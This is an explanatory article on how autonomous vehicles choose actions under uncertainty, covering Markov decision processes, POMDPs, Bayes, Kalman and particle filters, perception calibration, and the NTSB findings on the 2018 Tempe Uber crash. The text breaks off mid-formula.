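# How autonomous vehicles choose actions under uncertainty: estimating the scene, predicting outcomes and weighing harm

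## The decision problem: states, actions, uncertain outcomes and harm

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. The computer gets information about the road from sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. This information is incomplete because every sensor has a limited range and fidelity, objects block the view, and the scene changes while the computer processes a reading (Roff, 2018, *The folly of trolleys*). The future is even less certain, because pedestrians and other drivers make their own decisions.

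One way to choose actions under these conditions is to estimate the present situation, predict the situations that each possible action may lead to, estimate the injury to people in each, and prefer actions with low expected harm. *Harm* means the estimated injury to a person if a given collision happens. *Risk* means expected harm, which is the sum of each possible collision's probability multiplied by its harm. The mathematics grew out of operations research in the 1950s, and people in that field still use it to manage inventories and queues. Its central model is the Markov decision process.

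### A car, a parked van and perhaps a pedestrian

Suppose a car is driving along a two-way street towards a van parked at the kerb. The van hides the strip of road just beyond it, where a pedestrian may be standing, about to cross. There may also be oncoming traffic. The car can keep its speed, slow down, or move towards the oncoming lane to leave a wider gap beside the van.

Researchers have simulated scenes much like this one, and their models show what a designer has to specify before a computer can choose an action. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) describes the closest match, in which a car travels at up to 50 km/h and a pedestrian may step out from behind a roadside obstacle.

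The *state* is everything about the vehicle and its surroundings that affects what happens next. In the van scene it includes the position and speed of the car and of any oncoming vehicle, and whether a pedestrian is standing behind the van, exactly where, and with what intention. It does not include the van's colour. Designers have to limit the number of variables because each one multiplies the number of states. Schratter and colleagues described the car by its speed and its position in the lane, and the pedestrian by position (two numbers), speed and direction. Even after they rounded each variable to a handful of levels, they had about 1.5 million states for one car and one pedestrian. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, used only three variables: the car's speed, its distance along the path, and whether a pedestrian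 is crossing. That gives fewer than 3,000 states, but the pedestrian in the model never moves.

An *action* is what the vehicle does during one time step. The van scene has three actions. Schratter and colleagues gave their car five choices of acceleration, from speeding up gently to braking at 4 m/s², combined with a nudge left, a nudge right or neither. The nudges stay inside the lane, so their model has no action like the van scene's move towards oncoming traffic.

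The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. If the car in the van scene keeps its speed, in one possible next state it is level with the van and the road is clear, and in another a pedestrian is directly in front of the bumper. Schratter and colleagues treated the car's own motion as simple mechanics and the pedestrian's motion as uncertain. The pedestrian may pick any of several accelerations with equal probability, up to a walking speed of 2 m/s. Their transition model also includes the probability that a pedestrian appears from behind the obstacle at all, which the designers set and which matters a great deal.

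The *cost* is a number for how bad it is to take an action in a state. For a vehicle that tries to avoid hurting people, the natural cost is harm. The two driving models use cruder costs. Schratter and colleagues penalized hitting the pedestrian, regardless of how severe the injury was. Thornton set a penalty of 50 points for failing to yield to a pedestrian and 5 points for driving faster than 6 m/s while the crosswalk was out of sight, but included no penalty for injury. Both models also rewarded progress, because if harm were the only cost, the best action would be to stay parked. For readability, the equations below use harm alone.

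The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a cost for each further step into the future. With γ = 0.9, a cost one step away counts for 90% of its size and a cost two steps away for 81%. Discounting suits money better than injuries. The planner of Schratter and colleagues decides five times a second, so an event three seconds ahead is 15 steps away. An injury that far ahead would count for about a fifth of the same injury now at γ = 0.9 (an illustrative value), which hardly anyone would defend, and for about 86% at γ = 0.99. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) point out in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* that a problem with a fixed number of steps does not strictly need discounting. A problem without an end does, because the total cost could otherwise grow without limit. A designer who wants later injuries to count in full can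 therefore fix the planning horizon, which is how many seconds ahead the vehicle predicts and plans, and set γ to 1.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Slow down whenever a parked van hides the kerb" is part of a policy.

### The Markov decision process

Put together, these parts form a Markov decision process, or MDP, which mathematicians write as a tuple (an ordered list):

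$$(S,\ \{A(s)\},\ T,\ C,\ \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states, $A(s)$ the set of actions available in state $s$, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$, $C(s,a)$ the cost, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Most of the literature maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a cost, and changing the sign converts one into the other.

The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about $T$. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) states it for driving: the effects of an action depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. The assumption fails if the designer leaves a relevant variable out of the state. If the state held only a pedestrian's position, for example, her earlier positions would also help predict whether she will step out, because two successive positions show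 how fast she is walking. Adding her speed to the state makes that piece of history redundant. Intentions can be included in the same way. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives its simulated pedestrian behavioural parameters, one of which is how near the car comes before the pedestrian starts to move.

*Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) defines a policy in its most general form, as a function of the whole sequence of states so far. Under the Markov property, a vehicle can ignore earlier states, which greatly simplifies the problem. Cheng and Jaimungal (2022), in *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes*, prove that the best policy that uses only the current state does no worse than any policy that uses the full history, even when the decision-maker is averse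 to risk.

The set $A(s)$ carries an argument because a vehicle cannot do everything everywhere. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman–Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets*, who work on queues and inventories, define such a set by constraints. In its simplest form:

$$A(s) = \{\,a : g_i(s,a) \le 0 \ \text{ for every constraint } i\,\}$$

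An action is available if it violates none of the constraints. For a car, grip supplies one of them. Tyres can transmit only a limited force, and braking and steering draw on the same supply, so the braking rate $a_x$ and the sideways acceleration $a_y$ together have to satisfy roughly

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2}\; -\; a_{\max}(s) \le 0,$$

where $a_{\max}(s)$ is high on dry asphalt and low on ice. A car that already brakes as hard as the road allows has no grip left for a swerve. Speed matters because braking distance grows with the square of speed: from walking pace the car can still stop short of the van when it has almost reached it, while at higher speed that possibility disappears much earlier. Free space matters most for the third option in the scene, since moving over needs an empty strip of the opposite lane.

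Lauri and colleagues mention that planners for driving often rule out "illegal or impossible actions" to save computation. Physics already prevents the impossible actions, but excluding the illegal ones is a designer's choice. A car whose action set excludes crossing the centre line will not cross it even when that is the only way to avoid hitting a person. The designer can instead keep the action in the set and penalize it.

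### The Bellman equation

What remains is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected harm from state $s$ onwards if the vehicle makes the best possible choice at every step. The Bellman equation defines it:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \Big[\, C(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \,\Big]$$

For each available action, the expected harm is the sum of two parts. The first is the harm expected during the next step. The second is the harm expected from then on, which is averaged over the states the action may lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, and discounted. The best action is the one with the smallest sum, and that sum is the value of the present state.

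The first term, $C(s,a)$, already contains a prediction, because the harm comes from collisions that happen during the transition from one state to the next. It is the expected harm over the possible next states, $C(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, H(s,a,s')$, where $H$ is the harm done in that transition. With γ = 1, the value $V^*(s)$ is the lowest total risk that the vehicle can achieve over the planning horizon.

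In the van scene, the choices differ almost entirely in the second term. While the car is still some way short of the van, nothing can go wrong in the next fraction of a second, so the first term is about equally small for keeping speed and slowing down. But keeping speed leads, with some probability, to a state $s'$ in which the car is close, fast, and facing a pedestrian in the road. Every action in $A(s')$ then has a high expected harm, so $V^*(s')$ is high, which raises the second term for keeping speed now. Slowing down leads to states from which braking still works. Moving over lowers the chance of hitting the pedestrian but adds states in which an oncoming vehicle is too near. A rule that compared only the first terms would slow the car too late.

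$V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation. A computer can solve the equation by repeated substitution when the problem is small, but realistic driving has too many states to solve it exactly, so planners have to approximate.

### When the vehicle does not know the state

The MDP assumes that the decision-maker knows which state it is in. Roff compares this to chess, where both players see the whole board. An optimal MDP policy gives one action for "pedestrian behind the van" and another for "nobody behind the van", but the car approaching the van cannot tell which state applies.

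A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps everything in the MDP and adds three things:

$$(S,\ A,\ T,\ C,\ \gamma,\ \Omega,\ O,\ b_0)$$

$\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, where an *observation* is the sensor data from one moment. $O(o \mid s',a)$ is the probability of observation $o$ if action $a$ has led to state $s'$. $b_0$ is the initial *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible present states.

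In Schratter and colleagues' observation model, the sensors always detect a person in plain view, never detect a person behind an obstacle, and measure position and speed with normally distributed error. The report "no pedestrian detected" is therefore equally likely whether or not someone is behind the van. It rules out a pedestrian only on the pavement that the car can see.

After each action and observation the computer revises the belief with Bayes' rule. The revised belief sums up everything in the past that is useful for the decision, so a policy can take the belief as its input in place of the state. The Bellman equation keeps its shape:

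$$V^*(b) = \min_{a} \Big[\, \sum_s b(s)\, C(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b') \,\Big]$$

Here $b'$ is the vehicle's belief after it takes action $a$ and observes $o$. The first term now averages the harm over the states the vehicle may be in, and the second averages over what it may observe next.

That second average can be used to calculate how much information is worth. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at once means an expected loss of 45 points. After listening once, the expected loss from opening is still 6.5, so it is better to give up another point and listen again. If the second sound agrees with the first,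 the probability of having the right door rises to about 97%, and opening now earns between 6 and 7 points on average. Slowing down near the van can serve the same purpose as listening. The car loses a little time but sees more of the hidden strip before it commits itself. Lauri and colleagues also describe a car that slows at an intersection without signals to find out what the others intend, and gets across sooner as a result.

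Partial observation also makes it uncertain which actions are available. The car can measure its own speed well, but the grip of the road ahead and the traffic beyond a bend are uncertain, and it cannot always detect whether the opposite lane will stay clear for long enough. A planner can allow only the actions that are feasible in every plausible state, or it can also allow doubtful ones and penalize them according to their chance of collision.

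Not all driving software does this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) treats both models as usable, depending on how the perception system describes the scene, and recent work such as *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) still poses the problem as an MDP. That is reasonable on an open road where the sensors detect everything that matters, but dangerous beside a parked van, because a planner that treats its list of detected objects as the true state will proceed as if the hidden strip were empty. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a pedestrian walked out from between two parked cars. A planner that did not track hidden areas was still driving at its initial speed when it detected the pedestrian 5 metres away. One that did track them stopped briefly and let the pedestrian cross. The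 comparison somewhat favours the second planner, because it knew in advance that pedestrians could emerge from that gap and assumed a top walking speed of 0.84 m/s, exactly the speed of the simulated pedestrian.

### Choices that change later choices

Roff's main complaint about public discussion of autonomous vehicles is that people imagine a single choice with known outcomes, as in the trolley cases of moral philosophy. A vehicle makes a long series of choices under uncertainty and can revise each of them a moment later. Revision has limits because every action changes the state, and therefore which actions are available next. A car that slows down early can still stop gently. If it keeps its speed, it loses the option of a gentle stop and then of a hard one, after which it can only swerve, provided the other lane is free.

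Schratter and colleagues tested how a planner's settings affect the trade-off between speed and emergency stops. They simulated crossing scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, with the car at 50 km/h. Their POMDP planner slowed beside the obstacle before anyone was visible. When they raised the assumed probability that a pedestrian would appear, the car's average speed fell and it made fewer emergency stops. They also paired the planner with a separate emergency brake that could decelerate at 10 m/s², compared with the planner's own limit of 4 m/s². Both versions could avoid every collision, but the version with the emergency brake had a higher average speed because the stronger braking made a faster approach acceptable. They chose the cost settings by searching for a collision-free result on these same scenarios, so the lack of collisions is weak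 evidence of how the planner would perform on streets that look different.

Slowing down can leave a car with fewer options. In one of Thornton's simulations, the policy slowed the car to about 2 m/s behind a parked vehicle that hid a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The steering software planned a shorter distance ahead at lower speed. Nobody was hurt, but by the end the car had crept so close to the parked vehicle that it could no longer find a path around it.

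### From sensing to choosing, and round again

A vehicle that follows this procedure repeats the same cycle several times a second. In the van example, the sensors detect a parked van and a clear pavement in front of it, but get no readings from the strip behind it. The computer updates its belief that somebody may be there and that an oncoming vehicle is some distance away. For each of the three actions, it predicts how the scene may develop, estimates the injury in every predicted collision, and combines injuries and probabilities into a risk. It then picks an action. A moment later the car has moved, a little more of the hidden strip is in view, and the cycle starts again with new readings. Planners commonly work out a whole sequence of actions but use only the beginning of it. Chen, Huang and Chen's planner carries out the first action and plans again at the next time step.

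Few real systems keep these steps as separate as the description suggests. Some leave one out, as Schratter and colleagues did when they replaced the injury estimate with a fixed penalty. Some arrange them in layers, with a slow planner that decides whether to overtake and a fast controller that steers. Schratter and colleagues' emergency brake runs at a higher rate than the planner and can override it at any time. Others merge the steps. ALVINN, an early road-following system from Carnegie Mellon University that Lauri and colleagues describe, used a neural network trained to turn camera images directly into driving actions. Such a network need not compute an explicit probability that somebody is standing behind the van. If it doesn't, an engineer who suspects that it underestimates the chance of a hidden pedestrian has no number to check and has to infer the error from how the car drives.

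## Estimating what is around the vehicle

The standard method for revising a belief after each action and observation is the Bayes filter, which Lauri and colleagues give as one equation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\ \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

The computer performs this update in four steps. First, it predicts the probability of each possible next state $s'$ by adding up the probabilities of getting there from each state the vehicle may have been in. Second, it finds $O(o \mid s',a)$, the probability of the actual reading if $s'$ is the true state. Third, it multiplies the two numbers, which gives more weight to states that make the reading likely. Finally, it normalises the results by dividing them by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

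### One reading beside the van

Take the parked van again, with illustrative numbers. After the prediction step, the belief that a pedestrian is standing behind it is 0.02. Suppose she is not completely out of view, because the camera may catch her head above the bonnet or her feet under the chassis. If somebody is there, the detector reports a person with probability 0.6, which is its hit rate. If nobody is there, it still reports one with probability 0.05, its false-alarm rate. After a detection, the belief becomes

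$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.012}{0.061} \approx 0.20$$

and after a reading without a detection it becomes

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.4}{0.02 \times 0.4 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.008}{0.939} \approx 0.009.$$

The belief after a detection is only 0.20, even though the detector rarely gives false alarms, because only 20 out of 1,000 such vans hide a pedestrian. The detector finds 12 of those 20 pedestrians and gives 49 false alarms for the other 980 vans, so about one detection in five is real. An empty reading lowers the belief, but not to zero, because the detector misses four pedestrians in ten.

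A second detection would raise the belief to about 0.75 and a third to 0.97, provided that the errors in successive readings are independent. They often aren't. If a rubbish bin behind the van looks like a person in one camera frame, it will probably look like one in the next. A filter that treats ten such frames as independent will produce a belief close to 1 in a pedestrian who does not exist.

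### The Kalman filter

Positions and speeds can take any value, so for them the sum in the Bayes filter becomes an integral, which a computer usually cannot solve exactly. It can if the belief is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the motion is linear and all errors are normally distributed. The Bayes filter then reduces to the Kalman filter, which stores only a mean and a variance.

Suppose the computer tracks the distance to an oncoming car. It believes that the distance is 60 metres, with a variance of 4 m² (a standard deviation of 2 metres), and the two cars are closing at 20 m/s. The next reading comes half a second later. The predicted distance is 50 metres. The variance grows to 5 m², because the other driver may have braked or accelerated a little. Now the sensor gives a distance of 48 metres, with an error variance of 1.25 m². The filter combines prediction and reading as follows,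 where $m^-$ and $P^-$ are the predicted mean and variance, $z$ is the reading and $R$ its variance:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R} = \frac{5}{6.25} = 0.8$$

$$m = m^- + K(z - m^-) = 50 + 0.8 \times (48 - 50) = 48.4$$

$$P = (1-K)\,P^- = 0.2 \times 5 = 1$$

The new estimate is 48.4 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. With a much noisier sensor ($R = 20$), the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate would move only to 49.6 metres.

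The new variance does not depend on the reading $z$. If the sensor had given 30 metres, the estimate would have moved to 34 metres with the same standard deviation of 1 metre, even though a 20-metre gap between prediction and reading is a strong sign that something is wrong. A Kalman filter can therefore report a low uncertainty for a badly wrong estimate if its designer has set the noise values too low.

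### Particle filters

A normal distribution also has only one peak. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, and a distribution centred between these two possibilities peaks where she is unlikely to be. A particle filter can represent both possibilities because it stores the belief as many samples, called particles, each a complete guess at the state. The computer moves every particle at random according to the transition model, weights it by how well it fits the observation, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023) mentions both Kalman and particle filters as common ways for model-based driving systems to estimate uncertainty.

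With 1,000 particles for the van scene, about 20 would contain a pedestrian. After a detection, those particles have a total weight of 12 and the rest have 49, so about 200 of the newly drawn particles contain a pedestrian. The method can lose rare possibilities, so using fewer particles to save computing time is risky for a vehicle that has to avoid rare injuries. With only 100 particles, there is a 13% chance that none contains a pedestrian at the start. A later detection cannot then introduce one unless the designer keeps adding particles that contain pedestrians.

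### Several sensors and several objects

Sensor fusion, the combination of readings from different sensors, uses the same equation. The computer multiplies the belief by the probability of each sensor's reading in turn. If a lidar measures a distance with variance 1 m² and a camera measures it with variance 4 m², the combined estimate has variance 0.8 m², so it is more precise than either measurement alone. This calculation again assumes that the errors are independent, but heavy rain can degrade both sensors at once.

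The sensors also have to stay aligned. If a camera shifts slightly on its mount, its picture no longer lines up with the lidar's points. *UP-Fuse* (2026) describes a fusion method that gives the camera less weight where its information is uncertain, which helps with such shifts, sensor dropout and darkness. But the method does not correct the alignment, so with a severe shift it can do no better than the lidar alone. It also does not yet handle a degraded lidar.

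All of these calculations depend on matching each reading to the right object. The computer compares each new detection with the predicted position of every object it is tracking. In the example of the oncoming car, the detection at 48 metres was 2 metres from the prediction. The squared difference divided by the expected variance is 4/6.25 = 0.64, which is normal for a correct match. A detection at 42 metres would give 64/6.25, or about 10. A correct match exceeds 6.6 only about 1% of the time, so the software would probably treat that detection as a different object and start a new track. Mistakes are common in crowds. When two pedestrians pass each other, a simple matching rule may swap them and give each the other's direction of travel. More careful methods match all detections jointly, or keep several possible matchings for a few readings until one clearly fits best.

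The computer must also estimate what each object is. For example, a classifier might assign a probability of 0.4 to a pedestrian, 0.35 to a cyclist and 0.25 to something unknown. If the software passes on only the most likely label, it discards the other two possibilities, which have a combined probability of 0.6, and a small change in the image may change the label to "cyclist". The label affects the software's prediction of how the object will move, but it should not affect earlier measurements, such as where the object was a second ago.

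### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the approach from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains this sequence:

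| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and unknown | switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
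| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. Whenever the software changed the object's class, it stopped using the earlier positions. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so the software then usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The radar first detected the woman and estimated her speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed.

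Even when a label lasted for more than one reading and the software used the positions it had, it assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane. It therefore predicted that she would travel alongside the car's path, when she was walking across it. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could extend a pedestrian's observed motion if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

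If the car had responded immediately to a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, it could still have avoided the collision. Based on the recorded speeds, it was then roughly 48 metres from the point of impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits (7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s³). By the time the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer prevent the collision. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

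The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, due to distraction by her phone throughout the trip, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

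Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, which correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the actual impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself. The newer version also included other changes, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

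### Road users the sensors cannot reach

In Tempe, the radar and lidar detected the woman for more than five seconds. They cannot detect a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind the van, so an empty reading should leave the belief that one is there at 0.02.

Software can easily make the mistake of applying the hit rate of 0.6 to a place that the sensors cannot see. Every empty reading then counts as evidence that nobody is there. After ten empty readings, which may take only a second, the estimated probability that someone is there would be about 4 in a million. To prevent this, the computer has to work out which parts of the scene each sensor could have covered. A lidar beam shows that the space up to the first object it hits is free, but everything beyond that object remains unknown. Many systems store the result as a grid of cells, each with a probability that something occupies it.

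Planners can represent the people who may be in the unknown cells in several ways. Schratter and colleagues used the simplest, a single probability that a pedestrian will appear. A particle filter can spread possible pedestrians over the hidden area, simulate their movement, and delete those in cells that the sensors find empty. A more cautious planner places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the hidden area, about to step out. This requires no estimate of how likely a pedestrian is to be there, but it makes the car slow down for every parked van.

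Earlier readings can narrow down where in the hidden area someone could be. Suppose the car saw the whole strip behind the van empty 1.5 seconds ago, and people there walk at no more than 2 m/s. Anyone who has entered since can be at most 3 metres inside the edge of the strip. A runner could be farther in, so the assumed top speed has to be high enough to cover running.

The initial probability, or prior, is harder to justify. It could come from records of how often people step out on similar streets at similar times, but that rate differs greatly between the school run and a quiet night. In the van example, the detection would raise a prior of 0.002 to only 0.02, but it would raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.57. A planner might reasonably ignore the detection in the first case and brake in the second, even though the sensor reading is the same.

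### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random scatter in the sensor readings, and more training data does not remove it. A distant pedestrian reflects only a few lidar points, for instance, so any estimate of her position will be slightly imprecise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, which more data could fill. A network trained without examples of people pushing bicycles may misjudge such a person even in perfect visibility.

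A classifier's output does not distinguish noise in the data from a lack of relevant training examples, though the two need different remedies. A probability of 0.5 may come from a blurred image of something familiar or a sharp image of something strange, and a strange object may also get 0.95. To estimate noise, designers can train a network to output a variance along with each position. To estimate unfamiliarity, they can train several networks and compare their outputs, or measure how closely an object resembles the training examples. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach. It compares the network's internal description of each object with those of correctly detected objects in training, and adjusts the network's confidence accordingly.

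They also tested an ensemble of six networks, but its uncertainty estimates were poor. For each object, the method produces intervals that should contain the true position a given share of the time. Averaged over all such shares, the actual share differed from the intended one by about 29 percentage points for their camera-based ensemble, compared with about 4 for a single network trained to output variances. They attribute the error to the step that merges the networks' detections, which grouped objects that were close together. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using an ensemble this way in crowded scenes than against ensembles in general.

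The space behind the van fits neither category well, because more training data will not show whether somebody is standing there, but driving a few metres further might. A planner can take that into account.

### How far stated confidence matches errors

A perception system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the detections to which it gives a confidence of about 0.8, about 80% should be real. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the detections into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

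$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\, \big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of detections in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of detections. Position estimates can be tested similarly, by checking whether, for example, 90% of true positions fall inside the stated 90% intervals. *UQ-Loc* (2026), a lidar method for locating the car on a map, comes close to passing this test and is only mildly overconfident. Calibration seems to be harder for recognizing other objects. *Invascal* (2026) found that a standard network for labeling lidar points by type was clearly overconfident.

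Beemelmanns and colleagues measured how calibration changes when conditions do. They used nuScenes, a collection of urban driving scenes, and then added simulated faults and bad weather to the same scenes. They also tried isotonic regression, a standard correction that maps stated confidence to the accuracy observed on separate data. These are the average gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

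| | Camera, normal | Camera, degraded | Lidar, normal | Lidar, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Standard correction for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Correction that also uses familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The standard correction helped a lot in both conditions. But when the images or lidar readings deteriorated, the remaining gap was more than twice as large for the camera and almost four times as large for the lidar. Adding the measure of familiarity improved the degraded results only slightly. It helped more when the camera network was trained and corrected on scenes from Boston and tested in Singapore, where it reduced the gap from 5.1 with the standard correction to 3.6.

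The evidence is weaker for kinds of objects that were not in the network's training data. Common benchmarks contain animals, unusual vehicles, and boxes or debris on the road. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five of these benchmarks and scores methods by how well they separate unfamiliar pixels from familiar ones. These scores depend only on how a method ranks pixels from least to most likely to be unfamiliar, so it can score well even if its probabilities are far too high or too low.

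A more basic limitation of calibration error is that it covers only the objects a detector reports. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. One of them, YOLOv8m, found 54% of pedestrians on clear days but only 32% at night, while its calibration error fell from 0.020 to 0.014. The people it missed had no confidence score, so they could not raise the calibration error. Two other detectors were badly calibrated even in clear weather, with errors of 0.20 and 0.44. The one with the larger error also located objects poorly in clear weather, so its figures may reflect inadequate training more than the type of detector.

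A Bayes filter gives wrong estimates if the hit rate falls and the filter keeps using the old one. If the hit rate in the van example dropped by the same proportion at night, from 0.6 to 0.35, the correct probability of a hidden pedestrian after an empty reading would be 0.014. A computer that still used the daytime rate would calculate 0.009, which is too low by more than a third.

Designers can recover some of the missed objects by accepting detections with lower confidence, but this produces more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. They set a detector's confidence threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to bring misses back down to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. No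 car could brake for all of these, so the filter would have to reject nearly all of them by checking whether they persist from one image to the next.

Taylor and colleagues propose setting the threshold according to how many false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one missed object. If that number is λ, the software should keep every detection whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1+λ). They have planned tests of this rule but not yet reported results, and it works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. In the van scene, the possible pedestrian has a probability of 0.20, so the software would keep the detection if λ were 9 (a threshold of 0.1) but discard it before the planner could consider it if λ were 1 (a threshold of 0.5).

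## Predicting how the scene changes after each action

After the detection beside the van, the computer's belief that a pedestrian is there is 0.20. To compare keeping speed, slowing down and moving over, it needs two more estimates: how likely she is to step into the road, and how likely the car is to hit her after each action if she does. Both come from the transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$. A collision is usually many time steps ahead, so the computer applies the model repeatedly. The probability of one particular course of events over $N$ steps is

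$$P(s_1,\dots,s_N \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

The model has to cover unlikely events too, because most collisions start with one. It also has to predict road users' movements jointly, because one person's movement can cause another's. For example, an oncoming driver may swerve because a pedestrian steps out. A model that forecasts each person separately will far underestimate the probability that both happen.

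### Constant velocity

The simplest transition model assumes that everyone carries on at their present velocity. A pedestrian at position $x_0$ who walks at speed $v$ will be at $x_0 + vt$ after $t$ seconds. If the errors in her estimated position and speed are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_v$, the prediction has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_v^2 t^2}.$$

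With errors of 0.2 metres and 0.3 m/s, this is 0.36 metres after one second and 0.92 metres after three.

Assuming that road users keep a constant velocity works over short periods because nobody can change speed instantly. An oncoming car that starts to brake at 2 m/s² is only 0.25 metres short of its predicted position after half a second, but 9 metres short after three seconds. The model can't predict that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will step into the road, because her current speed is zero and the forecast keeps her there indefinitely.

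### Hidden intentions

A better model treats the other person's intention as a hidden part of the state. Suppose an oncoming driver may either yield to the car beside the van or go first. The forecast is then a mixture:

$$P(\text{future}) = P(\text{yield})\,P(\text{future} \mid \text{yield}) + P(\text{go})\,P(\text{future} \mid \text{go})$$

The computer revises the two weights with Bayes' rule. Suppose each weight starts at 0.5 and the other car then slows slightly. If slowing has a probability of 0.6 when the driver intends to yield and 0.1 otherwise, the probability that the driver intends to yield rises to 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86.

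The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of vehicles. If six nearby cars may each keep their lane, move left or move right, there are 729 combinations. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching*, reduce this number with a quick safety check. They first simulate each relevant vehicle as if no vehicle reacted to the others. If the result is dangerous, they simulate each of that vehicle's possible intentions, this time with reactions. For the remaining vehicles they use only the most probable intention. This saves a lot of computation, but an unlikely intention that passes the quick check is left out of the forecast.

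Drivers also differ in temperament. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, included such differences as hidden parameters. They predict each driver's acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic simulation:

$$\text{acceleration} = \bar a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^2\right], \qquad g^* = g_0 + \tau v + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{\bar a b}}$$

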